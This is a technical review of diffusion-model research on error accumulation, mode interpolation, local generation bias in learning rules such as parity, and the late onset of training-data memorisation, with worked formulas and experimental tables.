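Each sampling step uses the learned score, so small errors could add up over many steps. Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026), in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, study when this happens. They measure the distance between the generated and true distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the score has a root-mean-square error of at most ε at every noise level, the standard theory limits the contribution of this error to about

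ε√T

where T is the length of the noising process, not training time. The bound grows with T because the standard proof compares whole sampling paths. This can be too pessimistic, since later steps may undo early errors.

Giapitzakis and colleagues replace the factor √T with one that depends on how well connected the population is. The Poincaré constant C_P measures this. It is the smallest number for which the variance of every smooth quantity f is at most C_P times the average squared gradient of f. In a single Gaussian cluster, a quantity cannot vary much without having a substantial gradient somewhere in the data. With two separate clusters, f can be 0 in one and 1 in the other and change only in the empty gap. Its variance is then large and its average squared gradient is almost zero, so C_P is enormous. The new bound is about

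ε√(1 + log(1 + C_P)) + ε²T

plus a term for starting from pure noise. When ε is small and the population is well connected, this grows much more slowly with T than the standard bound.

For separate clusters, the researchers apply the theory to one quantity at a time. If a quantity has the same average in every cluster, its error stays limited even though C_P is enormous. Quantities that distinguish the clusters, such as the share of samples in each one, may still accumulate errors. This fits earlier findings that diffusion models can generate realistic images but get the proportions of categories wrong.

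The share of samples in a gap appears to be one of the well-controlled quantities, because true data from either cluster almost never fall there. If so, error in the score is enough to cause mode interpolation, without a long build-up of small errors. Giapitzakis and colleagues likewise note that researchers generally attribute physically impossible images to structural biases in the learned score. Their theory covers samplers that add noise, such as DDPM, so it does not rule out the trapping that affects DDIM.

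### The same smoothing prevents copying

The smoothing that fills the gaps between clusters also keeps a model from copying its training examples, because the empirical score jumps between neighbouring examples just as the true score jumps between clusters. In the capped example, the 0.3% of samples that end in the gap are the only ones that are not copies. Whether they are hallucinations or valid new samples again depends on whether the population includes data in the gap.

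Chen extends this result to training points that lie on a line in a high-dimensional space. With a smoothed score, samples still move onto the line, but they spread out along it instead of collapsing onto the training points. If the population fills the line, the model has recovered the population's structure from a few examples. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* describes a similar effect in images. When researchers add noise to two training images, mix the results and denoise the mixture, a trained network tends to produce a new image between the two.

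Some interpolation is desirable. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers steered a diffusion model towards intermediate attributes missing from its training data. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* proposes a temperature setting that spreads the weights of the empirical score over more training examples, but warns that setting it too high blends distant examples and produces unrealistic images.

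Ideally, smoothing would cover the distance between neighbouring examples but not between clusters. This is easy in the three-cluster experiment of Aithal and colleagues. Near the centre of a cluster, neighbouring training points are typically less than 0.00001 apart, while the gap between clusters is about 0.4 wide. Smoothing over a distance of 0.001 would produce new values within each cluster and leave the gap almost empty.

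Images governed by rules may have no such distance. Adding a pawn or a second white king to a chess position changes only one square, but the pawn can produce a valid new position, while the second king always produces an invalid one.

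## Why do models learn the parts of an image before the rules that connect them?

Diffusion models often learn the parts of an image long before the relations between distant parts. For example, a chessboard with two white kings can have well-drawn pieces on proper squares and be invalid only because of the relation between distant squares. Lu and colleagues attribute this delay to local generation bias. The starting noise in each region is independent of the noise elsewhere, so if the denoiser restores each region from that region alone, the results are also independent, and the parts are combined at random even if each is drawn perfectly.

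### Parentheses and digit sums

Lu and colleagues trained a UNet, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, on their parentheses dataset. The network also had attention layers, which let any part of the image influence any other, so its architecture did not rule out learning parity. The training sets contained 64 images with eight parentheses and about 1,640 with 16.

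The share of malformed images dropped almost immediately in both cases. About half of the samples were then hallucinations, the same rate as if the symbols had been chosen at random. With 16 parentheses, the model obeyed the rule only by chance until the end of training, so its many valid new images were not evidence that it had learned the rule.

With eight parentheses, the model eventually memorised much of its training set, and hallucinations fell to 25%. A model could reach that rate without learning parity if it returned a training image half the time and random symbols otherwise. Its output would then be 62.5% copies and 12.5% valid new samples.

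Lu and colleagues call their images of four digits with equal sums Quarter-MNIST. They trained a UNet and a diffusion transformer (DiT), which relies on attention throughout, on 470 of the 670 valid combinations. Both networks went through a phase in which most samples broke the rule, then increasingly repeated combinations from the training set.

| Source of the digits | Obeys the sum rule | Repeats a training combination | Valid combination outside the training set |
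|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Trained UNet | 20.6% | over 20% | under 0.5% |
| Trained DiT | about 90% | about 90% | under 0.5% |

A sample counts as a copy here if it repeats a combination of digits from the training set, even if the handwriting is new. The remaining samples, about 79% for the UNet and 10% for the DiT, were hallucinated or malformed. Comparing the DiT's valid samples with the training set shows that its accuracy did not come from learning the rule. A model that had learned the rule would have produced held-out combinations in 30% of its samples.

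### The Local Dependency Ratio

To measure the bias, Lu and colleagues introduced the Local Dependency Ratio (LDR). They choose a region R, such as the area of one digit, and calculate how strongly each output value in R responds to a small change in each input value. These responses form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian J. The ratio is

LDR = E [ (sum of squared entries of J for inputs inside R) / (sum of all squared entries of J) ]

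where E is the average over noisy images. A ratio of 1 means that the output in R depends only on the input in R. If the output responded equally to all four quarters of an image, the ratio would be 0.25. Because the entries are squared, a high ratio can hide a sizeable influence from elsewhere. For example, an output of 0.9x₁ + 0.3x₂ has an LDR of 0.9 with respect to x₁, although x₂ has a third of the influence of x₁.

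In measurements at five noise levels on Quarter-MNIST, the UNet's LDR for the top-left digit stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The DiT's LDR also started high, but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps as its accuracy rose. The DiT produced almost no valid new combinations, so this fall shows that it had begun to coordinate the digits to copy training images. A falling LDR does not always indicate copying, because in a test with correctly nested brackets it also fell as valid new samples appeared.

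The absolute values need some caution because these networks predict noise. The noise in x_t = √a_t · y + √(1 − a_t) · n is

n = (x_t − √a_t · y)/√(1 − a_t)

so each output pixel depends directly on the same input pixel. This raises the LDR even if the network's estimate of the clean image y uses the whole input, especially at high noise, where a_t is small. Comparing different training steps at one noise level avoids much of this problem.

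### Why training can favour local solutions

Lu and colleagues prove two theorems about a network with one hidden layer. For output i, hidden unit j contributes

a_ij · max(0, w_ij · x + b_ij)

where x is the noisy input, and w_ij contains one weight for each input. The theorems assume that the data are strings of bits, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and that any two bits are independent. Parity over three or more bits satisfies both conditions. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

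Theorem 5.2 concerns a network in which every hidden unit that contributes to output i depends on input i alone. It shows that training never connects such a unit to another input k:

1. The update to the weight on input k is the average of a product. One factor is x_k, and the other combines the prediction error for output i with whether the unit is active.
2. The second factor depends only on bit i and its noise, which are independent of x_k.
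3. The average of the product is therefore the product of the two averages.
4. The average of x_k is zero, so the update is zero.

This network's LDR is exactly 1 however long it trains. The network can learn to generate each bit correctly, but half of its strings will break the parity rule.

Real networks start with random weights on every input, so they do not begin in this state. Theorem 5.3 shows how training can bring them close to it if the initial weights are very small. The network's output is then almost zero, which makes the term in the loss that links the hidden units negligible. Each unit grows exponentially on its own. If the unit's weights and bias are rescaled to a total length of 1, the growth rate given in the proof simplifies to

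√(1 − a_t) · w_i · P(unit is active)

for units with a positive output weight. Here w_i is the weight on input i. Weights on other inputs use up part of the fixed length without increasing w_i, so the fastest-growing units depend on input i alone. Small differences in growth rate soon matter. If one unit grows at rate 1 and another at 0.8, the first is about seven times as large after 10 units of time and 400 times as large after 30.

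The theorem states that, for any c between 0 and 1, a sufficiently wide network very probably reaches an LDR above 1 − c. The proof uses a simplified loss that matches the real one only while the network's outputs are small, so it explains how the bias arises but not how long it lasts.

In a simulation with 2,000 hidden units and strings of 8 or 16 bits, the loss fell in three stages as the network learned first the best linear function, then the best function of bit i alone, and finally the optimal function of all bits. In this small case, local generation bias delayed learning the rule but did not prevent it.

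Lu and colleagues also say that any two symbols in their datasets are independent, but this is not true of Quarter-MNIST. Two zeros in the top row require two zeros in the bottom row, so this pair occurs in only one of the 670 valid combinations, whereas it would occur in about 4.5 if the digits were independent. Across all valid combinations, digits in the same row have a correlation of −1/3, and digits in different rows have a correlation of +1/3. The theorems therefore do not cover the digit experiment, but a hallucination phase still occurs there, so the bias does not require strict independence.

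### Why parity gives a weak training signal

The exact denoiser for parity shows how little the loss rewards a rule that connects many bits. Take a group of G bits x₁, …, x_G, each −1 or +1, with an even number of −1s, so that their product is 1. The noisy values are y_j = x_j + σn_j. If y_j were the only evidence, the best estimate of x_j would be the curve from the example with two training points:

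t_j = tanh(y_j/σ²)

The rule also provides information about x₁ from the other bits, since x₁ = x₂ × … × x_G. Any G − 1 bits in the group are independent, so the best estimate of this product is t₂ × … × t_G. The two pieces of evidence come from independent noise, which means that their log odds add up. An estimate of t corresponds to log odds of 2 atanh(t), so the combined estimate is

E[x₁ | y] = tanh(y₁/σ² + atanh(t₂ × … × t_G))

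The product shrinks quickly as the group grows. If each factor is 0.5, the product is 0.25 for G = 3, 0.03 for G = 6 and 0.004 for G = 9. When y₁ is zero and gives no information about x₁, using the rule reduces the expected squared error by the square of the product. The reduction is about 0.06 for G = 3, 0.001 for G = 6 and 0.00002 for G = 9, out of a total error of 1.

The noise level also limits the signal. The table uses y_j = 1 for every bit to show typical sizes.

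| Noise level σ | Estimate from the bit itself | Product for G = 3 | Product for G = 6 | Product for G = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |

The rule can noticeably improve the estimate of x₁ only at intermediate noise levels, and this range is narrower for larger groups. At low noise, the other bits determine x₁ almost perfectly, but y₁ already does too. At high noise, the other bits are too uncertain to help.

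Learning only part of the parity rule also doesn't help. A network that combines all but one of the other bits still learns nothing about x₁, because the missing bit can reverse the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested a counting rule, in which every image had exactly K white pixels out of 36, with K between 3 and 18. Their DiT learned this rule about as quickly as parity in groups of two, even though it involves the whole image. Each pixel adds to a count separately, whereas parity in groups of G pixels requires multiplying G − 1 values together. The number of values a network must multiply therefore matters more than how far apart they are in the image.

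### Real words and larger models

Letters in real words are correlated, so they also violate the theorems' assumption. Lu and colleagues trained one UNet on images of 1,000 common English words and another on images of common Chinese characters (1,000 according to the main text, 3,000 according to the appendix). Both models first produced blurred symbols, then nonsense made from clear parts, and finally copies of training images. The English model generated strings such as "profesing" and "pubility", and the Chinese model combined real components into characters that do not exist. The LDR was high during the nonsense phase and fell as the models began to copy.

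The researchers also examined FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two large text-to-image models from 2024. Both made spelling errors even when the prompt gave the exact words. The full Jacobian was too large to calculate, so the researchers added small random changes to the input and measured how the output responded. For the prompt "A blackboard with formulas", they report these values, where the step number falls as the image becomes cleaner:

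| Model | Step 50 | Step 40 | Step 30 | Step 20 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

These values are weak evidence of local generation bias. The researchers do not compare them with values for images without text or with correctly spelled text, and cannot explain the drop in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

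The formula in the appendix also appears to contain an error. To correct for the different number of coordinates in the two tests, it multiplies the result by the size of the whole input divided by the size of the region. This correction is unnecessary with Gaussian changes of equal variance in every coordinate. If the code follows the formula, the reported ratios are too high.

### Does locality come from the network or the data?

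Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace locality to the architecture. A convolutional network calculates each output pixel from a limited patch of the input and applies the same calculation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the denoiser with the smallest possible loss under these constraints. With the patch constraint alone, the estimate for pixel p is

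D(x; σ)_p = Σᵢ wᵢ,p · yᵢ,p, with wᵢ,p proportional to exp(−‖x_Ω − yᵢ,Ω‖²/2σ²)

where Ω is the patch around p. This is the formula for D_emp, except that each pixel compares only its own patch with the training images. Distant pixels can therefore settle on different images, which produces a mosaic of training patches. If the denoiser also treats all positions alike, the patches can come from anywhere in an image.

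A simple example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A local denoiser with patches of 3 × 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

Kamb and Ganguli generated images from the same starting noise with their formula and with trained convolutional networks, then compared the results. The median r², the share of variation in the network's output that the formula explains, was between 0.89 and 0.96 on four datasets of small images. The formula even reproduced the networks' trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these errors to the last part of generation, when the patches are less than about five pixels wide and no pixel's estimate can depend on how many legs or sleeves the garment has.

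The formula takes its patch sizes from the trained networks, so it does not explain why the networks use those sizes. It also fits networks with attention less well. For a UNet with attention trained on CIFAR-10, its median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical score. Many of this network's images resembled the predicted mosaics but contained more coherent objects.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the patch sizes come from correlations between pixels. They start with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is a linear function of its input. For data with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, it is

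D(x; σ) = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹x

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and σ = 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the estimate of the first pixel is 0.37x₁ + 0.28x₂, with an LDR of 0.64. If they are uncorrelated, the estimate is 0.5x₁ and the LDR is 1. Parity data have no pairwise correlations, so their best linear denoiser is completely local, whatever the architecture.

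In natural photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, and the filter's output at each pixel depends mostly on the pixels around it. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of centred faces, Lukoianov and colleagues found that trained networks also responded to distant pixels. For example, the output at one eye depended on pixels in the other. They could also create arbitrary long-range patterns in a network's responses by imperceptibly changing the training images. They conclude that the architecture's main role is to capture the patterns in the data.

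Their intervention on the data is strong evidence that locality does not have to come from convolution. DiTs also behaved locally in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, which supports the same conclusion. However, the Wiener filter uses only pairwise correlations, so it cannot show when a network will learn a rule such as parity.

A later study, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026), helps reconcile the two explanations. It compared local denoisers with UNets and DiTs that had attention. The median r² between them peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. Networks that can use the whole image therefore behave locally early in training and become less local later.

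Local estimates may lose little accuracy at low noise, where the pixels near p determine its clean value. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that estimates from small patches match the exact minimiser at low noise, but that larger patches are needed as the noise rises. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* describes a narrow transition during generation in which local denoisers must fail, although local denoising is possible before and after it. This resembles the parity example, where the other bits help only at intermediate noise.

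Locality also makes copying harder. Hunt and colleagues show that a local model starts to memorise when a noisy patch contains enough information to identify its training image. Identifying one image among 50,000 takes about 16 bits. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes a related argument by counting possible images. There are about 69 billion black-and-white images of 6 × 6 pixels, but only 512 patterns of 3 × 3 pixels. A modest training set can therefore contain nearly every local pattern while missing almost all complete images. A model that joins these patterns freely will produce many new images, including invalid ones if a rule connects distant patches.

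### Short-range rules come first

Some long-range rules are easier to learn because they build on shorter-range ones. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied this with an artificial grammar in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. A symbol at the top of a tree expands into a short group of symbols, each of which expands in turn, until the bottom level forms the visible string. Every symbol has m possible expansions. Low-level rules govern neighbouring visible symbols, and high-level rules connect distant parts of the string.

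The researchers trained UNets on different numbers of strings, using a version of diffusion for discrete symbols. They stopped training before the networks memorised the data, then checked whether 1,024 generated strings followed the rules at each level of the grammar. The networks learned the low-level rules from the smallest datasets and needed more data for each higher level. With intermediate amounts of data, they generated strings that were correct locally but inconsistent as a whole. The rules were learned in the same order when every training step used new strings, so the order does not depend on repeating a limited dataset.

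Their theory explains the order by the strength of correlations. If v is the number of different symbols at each level, the correlation that reveals a rule at level ℓ has a typical size of 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)). Random variation in a dataset of P strings has a size of about 1/√(v²mP). Setting the two equal gives the number of strings at which the correlation becomes detectable:

P ≈ v · m^(ℓ+1)

Each additional level therefore requires about m times as much data. Once a network has learned one level, it can treat different expansions of the same symbol as equivalent, which makes the next level easier to detect. The total amount of data needed grows as a power of the string's length, not exponentially.

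Favero and colleagues found a similar order in real data. A text diffusion model trained on web pages produced correct words before coherent sentences, and correlations in its text extended over longer distances as training continued. A model trained on ImageNet first generated textures, then areas of colour and vague structures. After 10,000 steps, it generated recognisable object parts that did not yet fit together. By then it had seen each image at most once, so these errors appeared before it could have memorised images through repetition.

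To measure this, the researchers compared generated and real images using the layers of an image-recognition network. The statistics of early layers, which respond to small details, converged before those of deeper layers. This is evidence that models learn the local structure of natural images before the global structure, although the network's layers, unlike the levels of the grammar, do not correspond to known rules.

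In the artificial grammar, every higher-level rule creates a correlation between a visible symbol and a group of symbols elsewhere, so a network can find the rule by building on what it has already learned. Parity creates no such correlation, because any G − 1 of the G bits look completely random.

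## Why does copying of training data begin late in training?

A network that minimised its training loss exactly would copy its training set. But training approaches that minimum slowly, and a model can generate good new samples long before reaching it. Two research groups independently measured the length of this period and found that it grows with the size of the dataset.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained UNets on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured the copy rate and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They identified copies with the same one-third distance rule as Gu and colleagues. FID compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and a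 lower value means a closer match.

FID fell at first and levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images N. This is the generalisation time, τ_gen. The copy rate stayed at zero until a later step, the memorisation time τ_mem, which grew in proportion to N:

τ_mem ≈ 300N

With 1,024 images, the formula puts the start of copying at about 307,000 steps. The model trained on that many images produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but at 1.62 million steps, 47% of its samples were copies.

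With roughly 330 training images, the model starts copying at the same time as its sample quality levels off. With fewer images, copying starts before that point. With more, the model goes through a period in which FID is at its best and it does not copy, and this period lengthens as the training set grows.

Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameter count, halved both of these times. The table applies these rules to two dataset sizes.

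| Base width | Parameters | τ_gen | τ_mem for 1,024 images | τ_mem for 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 | 610,000 | 20 million |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 310,000 | 9.8 million |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 150,000 | 4.9 million |

Larger networks therefore start copying sooner, but they also produce good samples sooner. The two times coincide at nearly the same number of training images for all three of these widths.

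In this experiment, τ_gen is the training step at which FID stops improving. FID compares whole sets of images and can miss occasional errors, so some generated faces may still be invalid at that step.

### Early stopping for images and text

If copying starts late, stopping training early should prevent it. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) tested this on several kinds of data in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained UNets with about 500 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 2,048 to 16,384 images. After 262,144 steps, the copy rate ranged from 1% for the largest subset to 100% for the smaller ones.

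For the model trained on 16,384 images, FID was lowest around τ_mem and rose afterwards. Stopping training at that point gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. The researchers calculated FID against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the model could not have scored well just by reproducing the subset it was trained on.

τ_mem again grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images. This makes it possible to estimate a stopping time from cheap experiments. Using only subsets of up to 2,048 images, Favero and colleagues predicted τ_mem for 16,384 images to within 12%.

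The same pattern appeared when Stable Diffusion 2.1, a large text-to-image model, was trained further on a small set of captioned images. With 8,192 training images, the samples after 8,192 steps were about as similar to their nearest training images as real images in the dataset were to each other. After 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled.

The researchers also trained a text diffusion model, which fills in hidden characters instead of removing Gaussian noise, on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. The model eventually reproduced whole passages with a few wrong characters, and τ_mem was again proportional to the number of passages.

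### Does repetition explain the delay?

A simple explanation would be that a network can copy an image only after seeing it a certain number of times. If the batch size is fixed, each image in a larger dataset comes up less often. In the CelebA runs with batches of 512, 300N steps amount to about 154,000 uses of each image, whatever the value of N.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation by training on the whole dataset at every step, using datasets of 128 to 512 images. At any given step, every network had therefore seen each of its images the same number of times, but τ_mem still grew in proportion to N. With four times as many images, the network needed to see each one about four times as often before copying began. Favero and colleagues also report that τ_mem hardly changed when they trained on the full dataset at each step instead of small batches.

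Marion and Wu, by contrast, found that memorisation began after about the same number of passes through the dataset regardless of dataset size or batch size, as the repetition explanation predicts. They trained UNets on subsets of CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images, and defined τ_mem as the step at which the held-out loss starts to diverge from the training loss. This step was proportional to the number of training images and inversely proportional to the batch size.

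Both results could be correct for different batch sizes. When batches are small, random variation limits how much the network learns from each step, so doubling the batch size can halve the number of steps needed. Once batches are large enough, enlarging them further helps little, and the number of steps matters most. The full-batch experiments show that repetition is not the whole explanation, but it may still matter at the batch sizes many researchers use.

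### Why details of individual examples take longer to learn

Each training step follows the average gradient over the examples. If a change to the network reduces the error on every example, the individual gradients reinforce each other and the network learns it quickly. If a change helps with only one of N examples, only that example's gradient pushes towards it, with a weight of 1/N in the average. A larger dataset therefore slows the learning of details specific to one example, even when every step uses all the data.

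Bonnaire and colleagues calculated this effect for a random-feature network, which has one hidden layer and keeps its first-layer weights at their random starting values:

s(x) = A φ(Fx/√d)/√p

Here s(x) is the learned score, d is the number of coordinates in the data, p is the number of hidden units, F contains the fixed random weights, and φ is a nonlinear function. Training changes only the weights in A. Since the score depends linearly on A, the training equations have an exact solution.

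The solution splits into separate components. Each corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of a matrix that records how strongly the hidden units respond together on noisy training data. After training time τ, the distance of a component from its final value has shrunk by the factor

exp(−2(1 − a_t)(d/p)λτ)

where 1 − a_t is the variance of the added noise. Components with large eigenvalues therefore converge first. When p is much larger than N, and N is much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two groups:

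- **Broad components.** There are d eigenvalues of about p/d. This cancels the factor d/p in the exponent, so the time needed to learn these components does not depend on N. Fitting them lowers both the training loss and the held-out loss.
- **Example-specific components.** There are N eigenvalues of about cp/N, where c depends on φ and the noise level. The exponent is then proportional to τ/N, so learning these components takes a time proportional to N. Fitting them lowers the training loss but raises the held-out loss.

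Suppose a broad component converges at rate 1 and an example-specific one at rate 1/N. After five units of time, the network has learned 99.3% of the broad component. It has learned 4.9% of the specific one if N = 100, but only 0.05% if N = 10,000.

Favero and colleagues extend the argument to kernel methods, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. At low noise, they split the empirical score into the population score and a remainder. Near each training example, the remainder points towards that example and has a size of about 1/σ. They show that the slowest part of this remainder takes at least about

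N/σ^ν

to learn, where ν is 1 for a standard type of wide network and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples this minimum. Because the bound applies only to the slowest part, it does not give the exact step at which copies appear.

These results are examples of spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn gradual changes in a function before abrupt ones, such as the empirical score's jumps between neighbouring training examples.

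### The effect of adding noise to the same image many times

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the slow components to the network seeing many noisy versions of each clean example during diffusion training. They let k be the number of versions per example, so k = 1 is ordinary regression with one noisy input per example. They study a matrix that measures how much a training update on one noisy input changes the network's output on another.

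For large N and d, the eigenvalues of this matrix that shape the learned score again form two groups. One group has values of about Nk/d and corresponds to broad features of the data. The other has values of about k and corresponds to the noise that distinguishes versions of the same example. A component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about Nk/(dλ) to learn, so the broad features take about 1 and the noise takes about N/d. The second group does not exist when k = 1.

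The researchers also tested whether these components cause copying. They used a kernel model of a convolutional network with up to 3,072 CelebA faces and eight noisy versions of each. They kept only the components with the largest eigenvalues, since keeping fewer components has roughly the same effect as stopping training earlier. The number of components needed for a good FID was about the same for every N, but the number at which copying began was proportional to N. They started these copying tests from noise used in training, so the copy rates are not comparable with those of other studies.

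In a second test, the researchers trained an ordinary UNet on 256 faces with a penalty that suppressed the slow components. It produced no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about 50% of samples were copies without the penalty, and the held-out loss was no worse. This is stronger evidence than the match between timescales because they intervened on the components directly. However, it comes from one small dataset, and the absence of copies does not show that the generated faces were realistic.

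### Overfitting without copying

A model can fit its training data closely without generating copies. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values. The analysis assumes that N and d are large and grow in proportion, and that each noise level has its own model. Under these assumptions, training passes through three phases.

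In the table, V is the variance of the zero-mean clean data, averaged over coordinates. The errors are in estimating the clean example, converted from the paper's errors in predicting the noise.

| Phase | Training time | Estimate from a new noisy input | Squared error per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Proportional to d | A linear estimate that uses the covariance of the data | At its lowest, no more than V |
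| Overfitting | A higher power of d | The average of the data | V |
| Memorisation | Longer than any power of d | The nearest training example | 2V |

During the generalisation phase, the network learns the directions in which the data vary most, then those in which they vary less. If training continues, it gradually loses this information and treats any new input entirely as noise. At low noise, the error of its estimates rises above σ², the error it would have if it returned the noisy input unchanged.

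The training loss nevertheless falls towards zero, because the network learns a narrow correction around each training example. It can restore a noisy training image almost perfectly while its estimate for a new image is close to the average of the dataset. In the memorisation phase, the estimate for a new image is an unrelated training image, and its error doubles because the variation of both images contributes to it.

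The corrections have almost no effect on generated samples. In high dimensions, a sampling path that starts from random noise stays nearly perpendicular to every training example, so it does not get close enough to any of them for the corrections to take effect. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the samples follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance depends on the training time. The proof covers the generalisation phase and the start of overfitting, but they expect the result to hold for longer.

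If it does hold throughout the overfitting phase, the samples eventually lose nearly all their variety. With a denoiser that always returns the average, D = 0, the deterministic sampling rule becomes

x_next = (σ_next/σ) · x

so every sample shrinks to zero, the average of the data. With a random sampler, the paper's equation for the covariance gives the same result, plus any noise that remains when sampling stops.

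For photographs, the average of the data is a blur, so the samples would count as hallucinations. But if the population is Gaussian, its average is the point of highest density, so each sample would be valid even though the model had lost the variety of the data.

Samples can also be wrong in the generalisation phase. A Gaussian distribution can match the mean and covariance of the data but nothing more complex. For example, a parity rule over three or more bits does not affect the mean or covariance, so no Gaussian model can represent it.

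Real UNets do not follow this sequence closely. In the CelebA experiments, FID stayed flat after τ_gen instead of rising as the images lost detail, and copying began after a time proportional to N. The theory leaves out convolution, the learning of new features, and the use of one network for all noise levels, any of which could explain the difference.

The random-feature calculation gives the time when the held-out loss begins to rise. According to the theory, this rise marks the start of overfitting in the lazy regime, not of copying. The two events are also separate in the CelebA experiments, where the training and held-out losses diverge some time before the first copies appear.

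### Limited capacity and large learning rates

Another explanation is that the network is too small to represent the empirical score of a large dataset, so it would not copy however long it trained. Bonnaire and colleagues accept that this happens above a dataset size that depends on the network. In their random-feature model, the threshold is N = p, where N is the dataset size and p is the number of hidden units.

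A network large enough to copy its training data still generates new samples first, so limited capacity cannot explain the delay. The CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 5.4 had about 500 million parameters, while its 16,384 training images contained only about 50 million colour values. It began to copy when training continued, so limited training time had prevented it from copying earlier.

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, offer an explanation based on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A one-dimensional example shows the idea. If the loss near a minimum is hw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

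w_next = (1 − ηh)w

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature h is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Otherwise, each step overshoots the minimum by so much that the distance does not shrink. The minimum that corresponds to copying is typically very sharp, meaning that h is large, so a large learning rate can prevent the network from settling there.

Marion and Wu point out that this argument describes where training can end, but not what happens during training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004, just below the level at which training became unstable. Memorisation did not start earlier in proportion to the learning rate, which suggests that large steps become less efficient. But the learning rate alone cannot explain why τ_mem grows with N, because the CelebA experiments used the same rate for every dataset size.

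These explanations are compatible. Capacity and the learning rate limit which solutions training can eventually reach, while the slow learning of example-specific details determines how long it takes a network capable of copying to start doing so.

### How complete is the explanation?

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models rarely copy their training data. In this explanation, memorisation time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on a large dataset normally ends long before copying would begin. Controlled experiments on faces, small photographs, text and artificial data strongly support this relationship, and several theoretical models give similar results.

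The case is weaker for the largest models. The experiments that trained image models from scratch used at most 32,768 images, so applying the relationship to datasets with millions or billions of images is a large extrapolation. The disagreement about batch size also makes it unclear whether to count training steps or passes through the data.

Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible part of their training data. A single memorisation time for a whole dataset can hide such copying. If an image appears r times among N examples, it contributes r/N of the average gradient instead of 1/N. The same reasoning suggests the network could learn its details about r times as fast. A model could therefore copy heavily duplicated images while almost all its other samples were new.

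The claim therefore convincingly explains why copying usually starts late, but it does not rule out early copying of particular images. It also concerns only whether samples are novel. Marion and Wu stress that samples generated before τ_mem need not have high fidelity, and they consider what models learn during this period the more important open question.

### Hallucinations before copying begins

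Favero and colleagues use the artificial grammar from their earlier work to show how a model can hallucinate without copying. The grammar has v symbols at each level and m expansions of each symbol. A model needs about v · m^(ℓ+1) training strings to learn the rules up to level ℓ. If it has that many, the number of training steps it needs is proportional to the same quantity.

With v = 16, m = 4 and three levels, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 strings. Networks trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings reached error rates below 15% before they began to copy. For networks trained on fewer strings, the error rate fell only when copying began. Nearly all their valid strings were therefore copies, and the new strings they generated before τ_mem usually broke at least one rule.

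A grammar with five levels and m = 3 shows which rules a model misses:

| Highest level of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of strings needed | 144 | 432 | 1,296 | 3,888 | 11,664 |

A network trained on 1,024 strings, enough to learn the grammar's rules at the first two levels, learned those rules well before it began to copy. Its errors at levels 4 and 5 became rare only after copying had started. Two networks trained on separate sets of strings produced very similar outputs before τ_mem, so they had learned the same incomplete version of the grammar.

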